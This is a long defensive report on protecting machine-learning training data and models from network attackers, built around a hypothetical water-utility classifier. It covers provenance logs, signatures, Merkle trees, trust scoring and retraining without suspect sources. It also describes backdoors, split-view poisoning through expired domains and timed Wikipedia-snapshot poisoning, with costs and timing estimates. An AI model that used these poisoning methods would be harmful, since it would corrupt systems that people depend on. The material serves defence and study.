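# Defending machine learning against network attack: data provenance, declined predictions, model authenticity and guaranteed inference

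## What a network attacker can do to a machine-learning system

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of a programmer's rules. Few such systems run on one machine. Training data arrives from sensors, websites or other companies, and engineers often start from a stranger's published model. The finished model goes out to phones or field equipment, and new inputs come in over similar links. Someone who can interfere with that traffic can change what the system does without breaking into the computer that runs it. The field of adversarial machine learning studies such attacks and the defences against them.

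Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Rescorla and Korver (2003) described the usual one for the Internet in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. They assumed that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two machines, and so can read any packet and can remove, change or forge packets without detection. They also assumed that neither machine has been compromised, because protection becomes extraordinarily difficult once one has. That is less safe to assume in machine learning, where a system may draw on many sources that its owner has never inspected. In this report, a network attacker is therefore anyone who can read, change, inject, delay or drop what passes between the parts of the system, or who controls one of its sources.

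### A water company's classifier

An imaginary water company wants early warning of contamination. Each of its 20 sensor stations has supplied 500 readings, for a total of 10,000. A reading is a set of measurements, such as chlorine, cloudiness and conductivity, taken at one moment. Technicians have labelled every reading "clean" or "contaminated". An engineer downloads a model from a public hub, a website where anyone can publish model files, and trains it further on these readings. The company then sends the trained model to devices in the field, which together classify 10,000 new readings a day.

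The model is a classifier, a program that computes a score for each of a fixed set of categories and assigns the input to the category with the highest score. A reading might score 0.97 for "clean" and 0.03 for "contaminated". Predictions with a score of 0.97 are not guaranteed to be right 97% of the time, even though the scores look like probabilities, and a reading that an attacker made up can score as high as a genuine one.

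Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. The training program runs the labelled readings through the model, measures how far the scores are from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. Because the program measures error only against the labels, if 40 contaminated readings are labelled "clean", it fits those false labels the same way it fits the true ones.

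The company might also let its stations train a model together. Each station would compute parameter changes from its own readings and send only those changes, called a model update, to a central server that averages them.

### What the attacker can alter, blur or remove

The attacker has three basic actions and, in this system, four things to use them on.

| Target | Alters | Adds noise | Removes |
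|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Relabels 40 of one station's contaminated readings as "clean" | Shifts a station's chlorine values by random amounts, so that clean and contaminated readings overlap | Deletes the readings from last year's contamination incident before they reach the server |
| Model | Publishes a doctored model on the hub under a trusted name | Makes small random changes to the parameters on the way to a field device, which lowers accuracy but leaves a file that still loads | Blocks delivery of a corrected model, so that field devices keep running the faulty one |
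| Model updates | Replaces one station's update with one ten times as large that pushes scores towards "clean" | Adds random values to several updates, so that the average wanders | Drops the updates of the stations that see the most contamination |
| Inputs | Overwrites a reading of contaminated water with a clean one | Jitters the cloudiness value until the two scores come out nearly equal | Drops all readings from one station for six hours |

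Noise is strictly a kind of alteration, but it has its own column because the owner has to measure it differently. The owner counts altered records (40 of 10,000), measures noise by its size (chlorine readings off by up to 0.1 milligrams per litre), and measures removal as a share of the data or a length of time. Noise and removal can also pass for ordinary faults, because real sensors drift and real networks lose packets, while a doctored model file has no such innocent explanation.

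*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, classifies attacks by what the attacker controls. Control of training data and control of "testing data", meaning inputs after deployment, match the first and last rows above. Control of the model covers both the model file and the updates. The taxonomy also lists control of the training program's source code, the ability to send queries and read the answers, and the ability to choose the labels. A network attacker may have any of these as well.

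The two schemes differ on whether removing training data counts as poisoning. The NIST definition of data poisoning covers inserting and modifying training samples but does not mention deleting them, and the taxonomy leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. An owner whose data travels over networks needs the wider definition, in which poisoning means changing, adding or removing training data, or changing model updates, so that the trained model misbehaves.

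One case in the taxonomy closely resembles the water company's. Some industrial plants use machine learning to detect attacks on their control systems, and operators often retrain the detector on data from normal running because signals drift over time. During that period, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors. The retrained detector then treats those signals as normal and misses the real attack. The attacker doesn't need access to the training server, only the ability to change what the sensors appear to send.

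In most documented poisoning outside the laboratory, attackers sent ordinary-looking traffic to a model that its owner kept updating. Vassilev and colleagues list such attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016, on Gmail's spam filter, which attackers targeted with large email campaigns, and on the VirusTotal scanning service, to which attackers submitted doctored malware samples. How common such attacks are is unknown. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports little public knowledge of which attacks people actually carry out, so the water company cannot estimate its risk from past incidents.

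### Backdoors and attackers who adapt

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. The doctored model from the hub might classify water well but label any reading with a conductivity of exactly 413.7 as "clean". A test on ordinary readings will almost certainly miss this, because they do not contain the trigger.

Brink and colleagues describe a backdoor as code that someone adds to the model, while the NIST taxonomy mostly treats it as an association that the model learns from poisoned training samples. The company is exposed to added code through the hub and to poisoned samples through its stations. In both cases the attacker must later get the trigger into a live reading, so protecting inputs also limits the harm a backdoor can do. The taxonomy calls it evasion when an attacker only changes inputs and the model has no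 backdoor.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. For example, if the company rejects any reading more than three standard deviations from a station's average, the attacker shifts readings by 2.9 standard deviations. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The NIST taxonomy classifies adaptive attacks as white-box attacks in which the attacker also knows which defences are in place.

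An attacker who knows how a defence works can defeat it, though there is some evidence that real attackers use simpler methods. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues recounts how Tramèr and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against 13 existing defences and got past all of them. It also describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had used no optimisation. A defence that has faced only crude attacks like these may work well for years, but its owner still can't tell how it would fare against an attacker who knows how it works, so relying on that record seems unwise for a drinking-water alarm.

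### What link encryption leaves open

In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker sits between two parties who each believe they are talking to the other, and reads or changes their messages before passing them along. Link encryption, the kind used for "https" addresses, stops this when engineers set it up properly. The receiving machine rejects any message that was changed in transit, and the connecting machine checks a certificate that ties the other side's key to its name. The water company should encrypt every link. But encryption protects data only between the two ends of a link, so many of the attacks in the table above would still work.

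In the simplest case, the attacker controls the data source, such as a station that sends false readings over a flawless encrypted connection. Data from the web can be falsified in the same way. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, warns that anyone who buys such a domain controls what its addresses deliver. Buying enough of a collection to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and sometimes $60. The buyer can obtain a valid certificate for the domain, so the connection raises no warning.

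The threat may also come from the other end of the link. An attacker who has taken over a publisher's account on the model hub can serve a doctored file that arrives intact, although a signature that the publisher made elsewhere would expose the swap. A gateway that decrypts readings from several stations and re-encrypts them for the next leg can alter them in between. Arkko and Farrell (2021), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, a draft that proposed extending the 2003 threat model, argued that systems often need protection against endpoints that are compromised, malicious or simply at odds with their users' interests.

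An attacker who cannot read encrypted traffic can still drop packets, and can often tell from addresses and timing whose packets they are. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) showed in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* that dropping the encrypted updates of five well-chosen participants in joint training cut accuracy on one class of text from 53% to 6%. The attack is even simpler against live readings, because a field device that receives nothing raises no alarm unless someone has programmed it to treat missing messages as a fault.

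### Unchanged, vouched for, correct

The company has to ask three questions about every file and reading it receives: has it been changed, who vouches for it, and is it correct? It needs different tools to answer them, and much false confidence comes from treating the answer to one as the answer to another.

An engineer can check whether a file was altered in transit by comparing its hash on arrival with its hash when it was sent. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one digit in one of 10,000 readings. But if the original hash is stored on the same server as the file, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

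A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The signer normally signs the file's hash, so a valid signature shows both that the file is unchanged since signing and that someone with the private key signed it. Rescorla and Korver point out that knowing nobody altered a letter that appears to be from Alice is of little use unless Alice, and not an attacker, sent it. NSA recommends both hashes and signatures for training data, with a signature on the original version and another from each person who revises it.

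Suppose that someone climbs the fence at station 7 and moves the sensor probe from the river, which carries a solvent, to a bucket of tap water. The probe measures the tap water accurately. The station computes a hash, signs the reading with its private key and sends it over an encrypted link. At the server, the matching hash and valid signature show that the reading came from station 7 unchanged, but it does not describe the river. If the reading goes into the training set with the label "clean", the model learns nothing about solvents from it. If it arrives as a live input, the model correctly classifies the tap water as clean, and the intake stays open while the solvent is in the river.

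An attacker can also make polluted water appear clean by replaying an old sensor reading. In a replay attack, as Rescorla and Korver describe it, the attacker captures a message and sends it again later, without needing to understand it. A signed reading taken on Tuesday, when the water was clean, still has a valid signature on Friday. Including a time or serial number in the signed reading lets the receiver detect the repeat. Cryptography can't detect that an attacker has put the probe in a bucket of clean water, because the probe still signs its readings correctly. Signed readings can also be false without an attacker, for example when algae covers the probe.

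Content credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. According to the NSA guidance, they help a reader judge whether the file is authentic, but they do not establish that its content is "true".

The company has to check whether a reading is correct against other evidence, such as a laboratory test of the same water, a neighbouring station or a second sensor that works on a different principle. Where such evidence is thin, the company can train the model in ways that tolerate some false records, or let the model pass doubtful cases to a person. These defences are weaker than a signature check. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic proofs of security, and that most defences are trusted because they worked in tests. Some methods do have proofs, but these hold only up to a stated amount of tampering, so they help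 only an owner who has considered how much tampering to expect.

### Writing down the attacker's reach

So the first task is to list what the attacker can reach, and how much of it. According to Rescorla and Korver, a threat model should identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out of scope, and the list should do both. The water company's list might begin like this.

| What the attacker holds | What they can do | How much |
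|---|---|---|
| The probe or signing key of one station | Alter, blur or withhold that station's readings | 500 of 10,000 training readings (5%), plus its live readings |
| A gateway that decrypts traffic from four stations | The same for all four, unless the stations sign their readings; then only withhold or delay | 2,000 training readings (20%), plus live readings from four stations |
| The publisher's account on the model hub | Replace the starting model | All of it |
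| An encrypted link to the field devices | Drop or delay messages | Every device on that link, for as long as the attacker keeps it up |
| The company's training server | Anything | Out of scope here; ordinary server security has to cover it |

The list should give the percentage of all training data that an attacker changes and the percentage of the affected class. If only 200 of the 10,000 training readings come from contaminated water, an attacker who relabels 40 of them changes 0.4% of the data but 20% of the examples the model has for learning to recognize contamination.

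It should also specify the kind of change an attacker can make, such as "up to 500 training readings, from one station, with any values and any labels", so that an engineer can later compare it with what a defence tolerates. "Some risk of data tampering" is too vague for that comparison. The easiest mistake is to leave something out, often a machine that nobody thinks of as part of the system, such as the gateway or the laptop on which a contractor enters labels. To find omissions, an engineer can trace one reading from the probe to the prediction, and one model file from the hub to a field device, and note every machine and person that can change it on the way.

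## Recording where training data came from and proving it is unchanged

The provenance of training data is the record of where it came from and what people and programs did to it. With hashes and signatures, an owner can prove before each training run that the data is what its sources supplied. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) contrasts this approach with statistical searches for poisoned records, which miss some of them and flag some clean ones. A hash comparison avoids both errors in practice, but it detects only changes made after the first hash is computed.

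### From the station to the training run

For one batch of 500 readings from station 7, the water company's procedure has six steps.

1. The station hashes the batch before sending it. If the gateway computed the hash instead, an attacker at the gateway could alter the readings first. SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit fingerprint, is a safe choice. MD5 and SHA-1 are not, because attackers can build two different files with the same hash.
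2. The station writes a manifest, a small file that lists the batch's hash, the station's name, the times of the first and last measurements, and the number of readings.
3. The station signs the manifest with its private key. This protects the readings too, because the manifest contains their hash.
4. The server enters the signed manifest in an append-only log, a list that people can add to but whose existing entries nobody can change or delete unnoticed.
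5. Before training, the server checks the signature, hashes the readings again, compares the result with the manifest and looks the manifest up in the log. If anything fails to match, training does not start.
6. Anyone who changes the data later writes and signs a new manifest that points back to the old one. This applies to a technician who adds labels and to an engineer who converts units or deletes readings from a broken probe.

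In the simplest kind of append-only log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Someone who rewrites entry 40 changes its hash, so entry 41 no longer matches, and repairing entry 41 breaks entry 42. The forger has to rewrite every later entry, and anyone who kept a copy of the newest hash will notice.

The log is most useful after a key theft. Suppose an attacker steals station 7's key in October and signs a false version of the June readings, with a June date. The signature is valid, but the log shows that the manifest arrived in October. Stokes and colleagues cite this as an advantage of a log over signatures alone, since a signature's date comes from a local clock that an attacker may have set. The log also exposes an attacker who serves an old, validly signed version of the data after the company has corrected it. However, the log's operator could show one version of the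 log to the training server and another to an auditor, so the server and the auditor should regularly compare their newest hashes.

### The VAMP design

VAMP is an early full description of this method. Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft Research adapted it from AMP, a system for authenticating news images, video and audio. VAMP covers the training software and the finished model as well as the data. Each object has a signed manifest, which can point to the manifests of the objects used to make that object.

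Together the pointers form a provenance graph. They lead from the water company's field model back to the training program, the starting model from the hub and the labelled data set, and from the data set back to the 20 station batches and the technicians' labels. An engineer can also follow the graph forwards. If station 12's probe turns out to have been faulty since July, the engineer can trace the bad readings to every model that learned from them.

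VAMP has three ways of tying a manifest to a file. The publisher can compute one hash over the whole file, which suits a small data set or a program. For a large file, the publisher can divide it into chunks of fixed length and hash each one, so that several processors can check them at once. The chunks can also vary in length to match minibatches, which are the small groups of records that a training program processes together. The program can then check each minibatch as it is loaded, which catches changes made after the check before training. But engineers usually choose the minibatch size by experiment, so the publisher has to prepare a separate set of hashes for every size they might try.

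Many existing programs would fail to read a data file with a manifest inside it. VAMP therefore allows the manifest to be stored in an online database or in a separate file, such as `training.csv.man` for `training.csv`.

Stokes and colleagues assume that the computers VAMP runs on, their operating systems, the manifest database, the software tools, the log, the certificate authorities and the hash functions are all secure. An attacker who controls the training server can skip the check. The water company's threat model already leaves that server to ordinary security measures, so the assumption fits, but VAMP adds no protection there. Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service on Microsoft's Azure cloud but reported no tests of it against attacks, so the case for it rests on the logic of its design.

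### Checking one chunk without the rest

VAMP stores its chunk hashes as an ordered list. For a million records with a 32-byte hash each, the list takes 32 megabytes, and checking a single record against the signature requires all of it. A Merkle tree reduces the hashes needed for that check to a few hundred bytes.

Suppose the water company divides its 10,000 readings into eight chunks of 1,250 and hashes each chunk to get h1 through h8. It then joins h1 and h2 and hashes the result to get h12, and does the same with the other pairs. Two more rounds leave a single hash, the root, which is the only one the company signs. If an attacker alters one reading in chunk 6, one hash changes at each level, including the root.

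| Level | Hashes | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 | h6 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 | h56 |
| Halves | h1234, h5678 | h5678 |
| Root | h12345678 | h12345678 |

Suppose a contractor has only chunk 6 and the signed root. To check the chunk, the contractor needs three hashes, h5, h78 and h1234, which are the siblings of the hashes on the path from chunk 6 to the root. The contractor hashes the chunk to get h6, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234. If the result equals the signed root, the chunk is unchanged. The siblings can come from an untrusted server, because nobody knows a practical way to find false ones that would make an altered chunk produce the signed root.

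The number of sibling hashes needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of chunks, rounded up, so doubling the number of chunks adds only one hash. Eight chunks require 3 hashes, the 10,000 readings require 14 if each is its own chunk, and a million records require 20, which take up 640 bytes.

The tree also shows which chunk was changed. A server that has both the original tree and the tree of the received data can compare them from the root down. The roots differ, h1234 matches but h5678 does not, and so on down to chunk 6. The company could then discard only the 1,250 readings in that chunk instead of all 10,000. But if it always discards altered chunks, an attacker could make it discard everything by changing one reading in each, so it is better to ask the station for a clean copy first.

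### Current guidance and its uptake

NSA's 2025 data security sheet, written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others, recommends most of these steps. It advises keeping a signed provenance database with an append-only record of changes, so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. When someone makes a lasting change to a record, such as cropping an image, the owner should store the result as a new entry and document the change. The owner should check the database's certificate at every training run and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database. NSA recommends signing with the newer standards meant to resist quantum computers. It also acknowledges that owners sometimes have to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with an append-only record. An owner could delete only the data and keep the hashes in the log.

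The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops the content credentials standard for media files, has extended it to machine learning. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the VAMP paper and follows much of its design. A data set in one file has one credential, while a data set of many files has a top-level manifest that lists each file's address and hash. Text and binary data files have no room for an embedded manifest, so it goes in a separate "sidecar" file.

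Engineers usually keep some records for training and others for testing, and an attacker can do damage by moving records between the two without changing any of them. If every reading with solvent in it were moved to the test set, the water company's model would never learn about solvents. C2PA therefore suggests separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation sets. It also warns that even changing the order of the training records can poison a model.

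NSA followed its sheet in March 2026 with guidance on AI supply chains. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, the guidance covers training data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services. C2PA (2026) dates version 2.3 of its technical specification to January, and its advice on data sets has barely changed from the previous edition.

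There is little evidence that data publishers use C2PA credentials. The guidance's own example is a demonstration repository with a single video in each part of the data set, and C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) is about labelling media. Formal standards may do more to encourage record-keeping. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (December 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers to document the web address and time of acquisition of public training data, according to AI News. These records help an investigator after an incident, but they don't establish what data the address delivered.

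### Data sets that are lists of web addresses

The maintainers of some image collections publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images separately. A maintainer can sign the list, but the signature covers only the addresses and captions.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) named the resulting attack split-view poisoning. The maintainer saw one image at an address when building the list, and the person who trains a model later receives a different one. The easiest way to carry out the attack is to buy expired domains, and summaries, including NSA's, tend to describe it as just that. An attacker can also break into a website or pressure its owner.

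The prices of $60 and $1,000 that NSA quotes for buying such domains come from Carlini and colleagues. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of any of the ten data sets they studied. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces. New lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

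To test whether such small shares matter, Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on a local copy of LAION-400M. The attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers looked for purchasable images whose captions already contained a chosen word, such as "apple". They replaced 1,000 of these, about 0.00025% of the data set, with one unrelated picture and trained a model on the result. They did this for ten words at once, and in 60% of cases the model assigned the picture to the chosen category. A second version, meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, worked for 90% of the pictures.

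They also bought several expired domains from each data set and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered requests with an error message instead of an image. They searched two of the data sets for signs of real attacks and found none. The one suspicious domain in the first data set belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

The fix is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image along with its address, and to have the download program discard any image whose hash does not match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, hashes were added to six data sets: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the downloads they observed. However, three large data sets released after the first version of their paper still had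 no hashes.

Hashes also fail to protect a dataset when they cover the wrong data or are never checked. LAION had previously released hashes of the address and caption text, which left the images unprotected. FaceScrub and PubFig, another face collection, had hashes of the images, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one had any way to check them. A dataset's owner can test whether a download program checks hashes by changing one byte of a file and seeing whether the program rejects it.

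### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way. People train models on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the page is copied stays in that snapshot for good. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning, because the attacker edits the page just before the snapshot.

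The attacker has to know when the snapshot program will reach a given article. English Wikipedia's program works through the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady speed, and its start time is public. The estimate is therefore:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the program reached the article last time − start of the last snapshot)

An article that was reached 5 hours and 20 minutes into the previous snapshot will be reached at about the same point in the next. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could therefore time an edit to within an hour of the right moment on average. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early gives volunteers time to undo it, though about 32% of the reversions in the study took longer than an hour. With timing that best balanced these two risks, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into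 an English snapshot.

NSA's sheet presents the figure as a ceiling, "as much as 6.5%". Carlini and colleagues call it conservative because it assumes one attempt per article and timing unfavorable to the attacker. But they also expect edit limits and IP address bans to stop anyone from poisoning that much of Wikipedia. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. They worked entirely from public edit histories and made no edits.

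Hashes don't help here, because the poisoned page is what Wikipedia published. Two fixes force the attacker to keep control of a page for longer. One is to take the articles in random order. If volunteers need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and a snapshot takes 24 hours, this protects about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) from an edit made at a random time. The other is to hold the snapshot back and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that volunteers would catch 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither fix works well for pages that few people watch, or for edits that look fine to a human reader but affect a model.

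Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. It is unclear whether Wikipedia has changed its procedure since, and the NSA still described the snapshots in 2025 as happening at known times. Even if nothing has changed, someone who trains on Wikipedia can download a snapshot, wait a few days, and then drop any page whose snapshot version a volunteer has since reverted.

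### When a harmless change breaks the match

An image's hash changes completely if a website resizes the image or saves it in a new format, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the change was an attack or routine maintenance. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on CC3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A user who insisted on a match would lose two thirds of the original collection. The researchers said that LAION-400M's maintainers made its hashes optional to avoid such losses, because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

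A perceptual hash is a compromise that mainly protects against accidental changes. It stays nearly the same when an image looks nearly the same, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that keeps the old hash. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes.

Where law and budget allow, it is better to keep a private copy of the data from the day it was collected. Otherwise, the owner can treat changed images as new, unverified data. NSA advises maintainers to periodically download their own lists again, inspect any changed items, and remove or flag them.

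If an engineer at the water company opens a batch in a spreadsheet and the program rewrites the dates, the hash will no longer match, although no measurement has changed. After a few such false alarms, people start to ignore them. The company owns its data, so it can avoid most of this problem. It should keep the original file untouched and make every correction with a script that has its own manifest. The server can then rerun the script on the original and check that the result has the expected hash.

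### False data with a perfect record

General crawls of the web, such as Common Crawl, have no trusted original to hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to control many of them. They leave the details to future work. NSA advises organizations that cannot vet such data not to use it.

Even the water company's own record starts only when the station computes a hash. If an attacker inside station 7 deletes 12 readings before then, the remaining readings still pass every check. The company would notice the gap if the probe numbered its readings consecutively, unless the attacker also controlled the numbering.

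The link between the data and the model is weaker than the rest. A manifest that lists a model's training data is a claim signed by whoever trained the model, and they could have used other data. C2PA also allows a statement about the software and machine that produced the model. The company still has a reliable link from every reading to its station, which it can use to test whether any station's data is making the model worse.

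## Scoring data sources and removing harmful ones

If an attacker makes station 7 sign false readings, the signatures still show which readings came from station 7. The water company can then judge them as a group, which helps because a pattern across 500 readings is easier to see than a fault in one. The company can score each station on its records and on how well its readings agree with those from other stations. It can also train the model without a station's readings and see whether accuracy improves.

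### Measures that need no training

The simplest measure is the share of readings with a verified origin. If 9,400 of the 10,000 readings have a valid signature and a matching log entry, the share is 94%. The company should also calculate this share for each station and each label. If only 120 of the 200 readings labelled "contaminated" pass both checks, the share is 60% for the label that an attacker would most like to damage.

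Another measure is how complete each reading's chain is. If a station takes a reading, a script converts its units, and a technician labels it, the reading should have three manifests. With only two, its chain is 67% complete. A missing manifest for the label is worse than one for the unit conversion, because the company can rerun the conversion, but an unsigned label could have come from anyone.

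Completeness should also cover readings that never arrived. *Demonstrating a lightweight data provenance for sensor networks* describes a scheme in which each node that relays a packet adds to a compact code inside it. The base station decodes the packet's route from this code, and can detect dropped packets and identify the node responsible.

The company can also measure how often stations on the same pipe agree. If the chlorine readings at stations 7 and 8 are within 0.1 milligrams per litre of each other in 96% of hours in May but 71% in June, something has changed at one of them, though the figure doesn't show which.

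### Updating a trust score by hand

Lim, Moon and Bertino (2010), in *Provenance-based Trustworthiness Assessment in Sensor Networks*, combined agreement and origin into a score between 0 and 1. Every reading has a score, and so does every node that handles readings, such as a station or a gateway. Good readings raise a node's score, and a trusted node raises the scores of its readings, so the server updates both in a cycle:

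1. starting score of the reading = lowest score of any node that handled it
2. agreement score = probability that a value drawn from a bell curve, fitted to all readings of the same event, would be at least as far from the mean
3. new reading score = c × starting score + (1 − c) × agreement score
4. new node score = c × old node score + (1 − c) × average new score of the node's readings

The constant c sets how much history counts. Lim and colleagues used ½ in both places and started every node at 1.

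Suppose several stations measure chlorine in the same water, and their readings have a mean of 0.50 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of 0.10. Station 7 reports 0.70, two standard deviations too high, so the agreement score is about 0.05. Station 7 and its gateway both have a score of 1, so the reading starts at 1. The reading's new score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.52, and the station's new score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.52 = 0.76. If the next two readings are just as far off, the station's score falls to 0.58 and then 0.45.

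A score of 0.45 is close to what an honest station gets, because genuine readings that follow the bell curve have an average agreement score of 0.5. Lim and colleagues intend the scores for comparison only, so the company should look for a station that scores well below the others instead of setting a fixed pass mark.

The agreement score also depends on the route. Two similar values raise each other's scores more if they arrived by different routes, and two dissimilar values lower each other's scores more if they arrived by similar routes. At the default setting, this adjustment moves a reading by at most 0.2 standard deviations, which would put station 7's agreement score between 0.03 and 0.07. The gateway has a larger effect. If one bad station lowers its gateway's score, the honest stations behind that gateway lose points too, because a reading starts with the lowest score on its route.

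Lim and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated network into which they injected random wrong values. Scores fell, then recovered when correct values returned. They did not test attackers who coordinate. A new station also starts with full trust, which would help an attacker who can register new sources.

*ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) instead starts newcomers with a reputation of 0.3 to 0.5. It weights each training record by multiplying four scores: its consistency with other records, whether someone has verified it, the contributor's reputation, and its freshness. A fresh record with 0.9 for consistency and 0.8 for both verification and reputation has a weight of 0.58. The same record from an unverified newcomer, with 0.25 for verification and 0.4 for reputation, has a weight of 0.09.

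Multiplying is risky if the scores are poor. When Zahn and colleagues replaced the trust signals with random noise, results were up to 85% worse than with a method that used consistency alone. Their safer variant ignores the trust signals when they conflict with consistency, and weights all records equally when every source looks trustworthy. They present this as a guarantee, but an attacker who fakes good credentials for every poisoned source could trigger the equal weighting, which would return the company to ordinary training.

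Their most useful finding was that scoring whole contributors improved results 1.3 to 5.3 times as much as scoring single records when the corruption was too subtle to detect record by record.

### Retraining without one source at a time

A station with valid signatures and a decent trust score can still harm the model. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured this harm directly in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. Their main method needs a trusted set, a small collection of independently checked examples. For the water company, this could be 200 readings checked against laboratory tests of the same water.

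1. Set the trusted readings aside and group the rest by station.
2. Train one model on all the groups, and another on all the groups except station 1's.
3. Test both models on the trusted set. If the model without station 1 is more accurate, flag station 1 and remove its readings for good.
4. Do the same for each other station in turn, using only the readings that remain.

Baracaldo and colleagues also suggest grouping data by firmware version, location or user account instead of by station. The best choice is whatever an attacker would have had to take over.

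The method flags a source for any drop in accuracy, however small. With 200 trusted readings, each reading accounts for half a percentage point of accuracy, so the method will flag some honest stations by chance. The company would do better to repeat each comparison with different random starting parameters and remove a station only when the drop in accuracy is consistently larger than the variation between runs.

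An earlier method, reject on negative impact (RONI), does the same test on single records. It needs at least one training run per record, or 10,000 for the water company. Grouping by station needs only 21 runs, one with every station and one for each station left out. If a run takes ten minutes, grouping reduces the total time from 69 days to 3.5 hours. It also makes the effect easier to see, since one bad reading in 10,000 barely changes a model.

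Baracaldo and colleagues have a second method for owners who have no trusted set.

1. Group the readings by station, and randomly put half of each station's readings in a training set and half in an evaluation set.
2. Train one model on the whole training set, and another on the training set without station 1's readings.
3. Test both models on the evaluation set without station 1's readings.
4. If the model without station 1 is more accurate, remove station 1 from both sets for good. Then do the same for each other station.

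The paper's prose is a better guide to implementation than its pseudocode, because one line of the pseudocode, taken literally, keeps only the flagged source's evaluation data and discards the data from every other source.

### Why the suspect has to leave the evaluation set

A small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues shows what happens if step 3 leaves the suspect's readings in. They generated 200 genuine points, each with one measurement, x, and a label of 0 or 1. The label is more likely to be 1 when x is above 0, so the best boundary between the classes is at 0. They then added 30 poison points labeled 0, placing 10 at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1. (The paper gives the total as 240, but these numbers add up to 230.) They used half of the points for training and half for evaluation.

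| Training data | Evaluation data | Boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 2.84 | 82% |
| Without the poison | Everything | −0.20 | 78% |
| Without the poison | Without the poison | −0.20 | 93% |

The poisoned model puts x = 1 in class 0, because 1 is below its boundary of 2.84. This is wrong, but it counts as correct because it matches the false labels in the evaluation set. The clean model, whose boundary is close to the true one, puts x = 1 in class 1, which counts as an error. Removing the poisoned source therefore lowers measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, and the owner concludes that the source was helping. If the owner also removes the poison from the evaluation set, accuracy is 93% and the method flags the source.

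The improvement from 82% to 93% probably overstates the gain somewhat. The 82% appears to come from the evaluation set with the poison still in it. The algorithm would test both models on the cleaned set, but the poisoned model's score on that set isn't given. The comparison does show why provenance is necessary, since without it the owner couldn't tell which evaluation points came from the suspect source.

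### How well it worked in 2017

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the trusted-set method on simulated devices that supplied training data to a support vector machine, a simple classifier. In the test on synthetic data, which used 1,000 training points, two of the 12 devices sent only poisoned data. The method needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than having no defence, and with 280 it detected poison almost perfectly. On images of handwritten 4s and 0s, it already helped with 90 trusted points.

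They then varied the share of compromised devices from 10% to 70%, again on synthetic data. The table gives average accuracy for some of the settings. "Perfect detection" refers to a model trained only on the genuine points.

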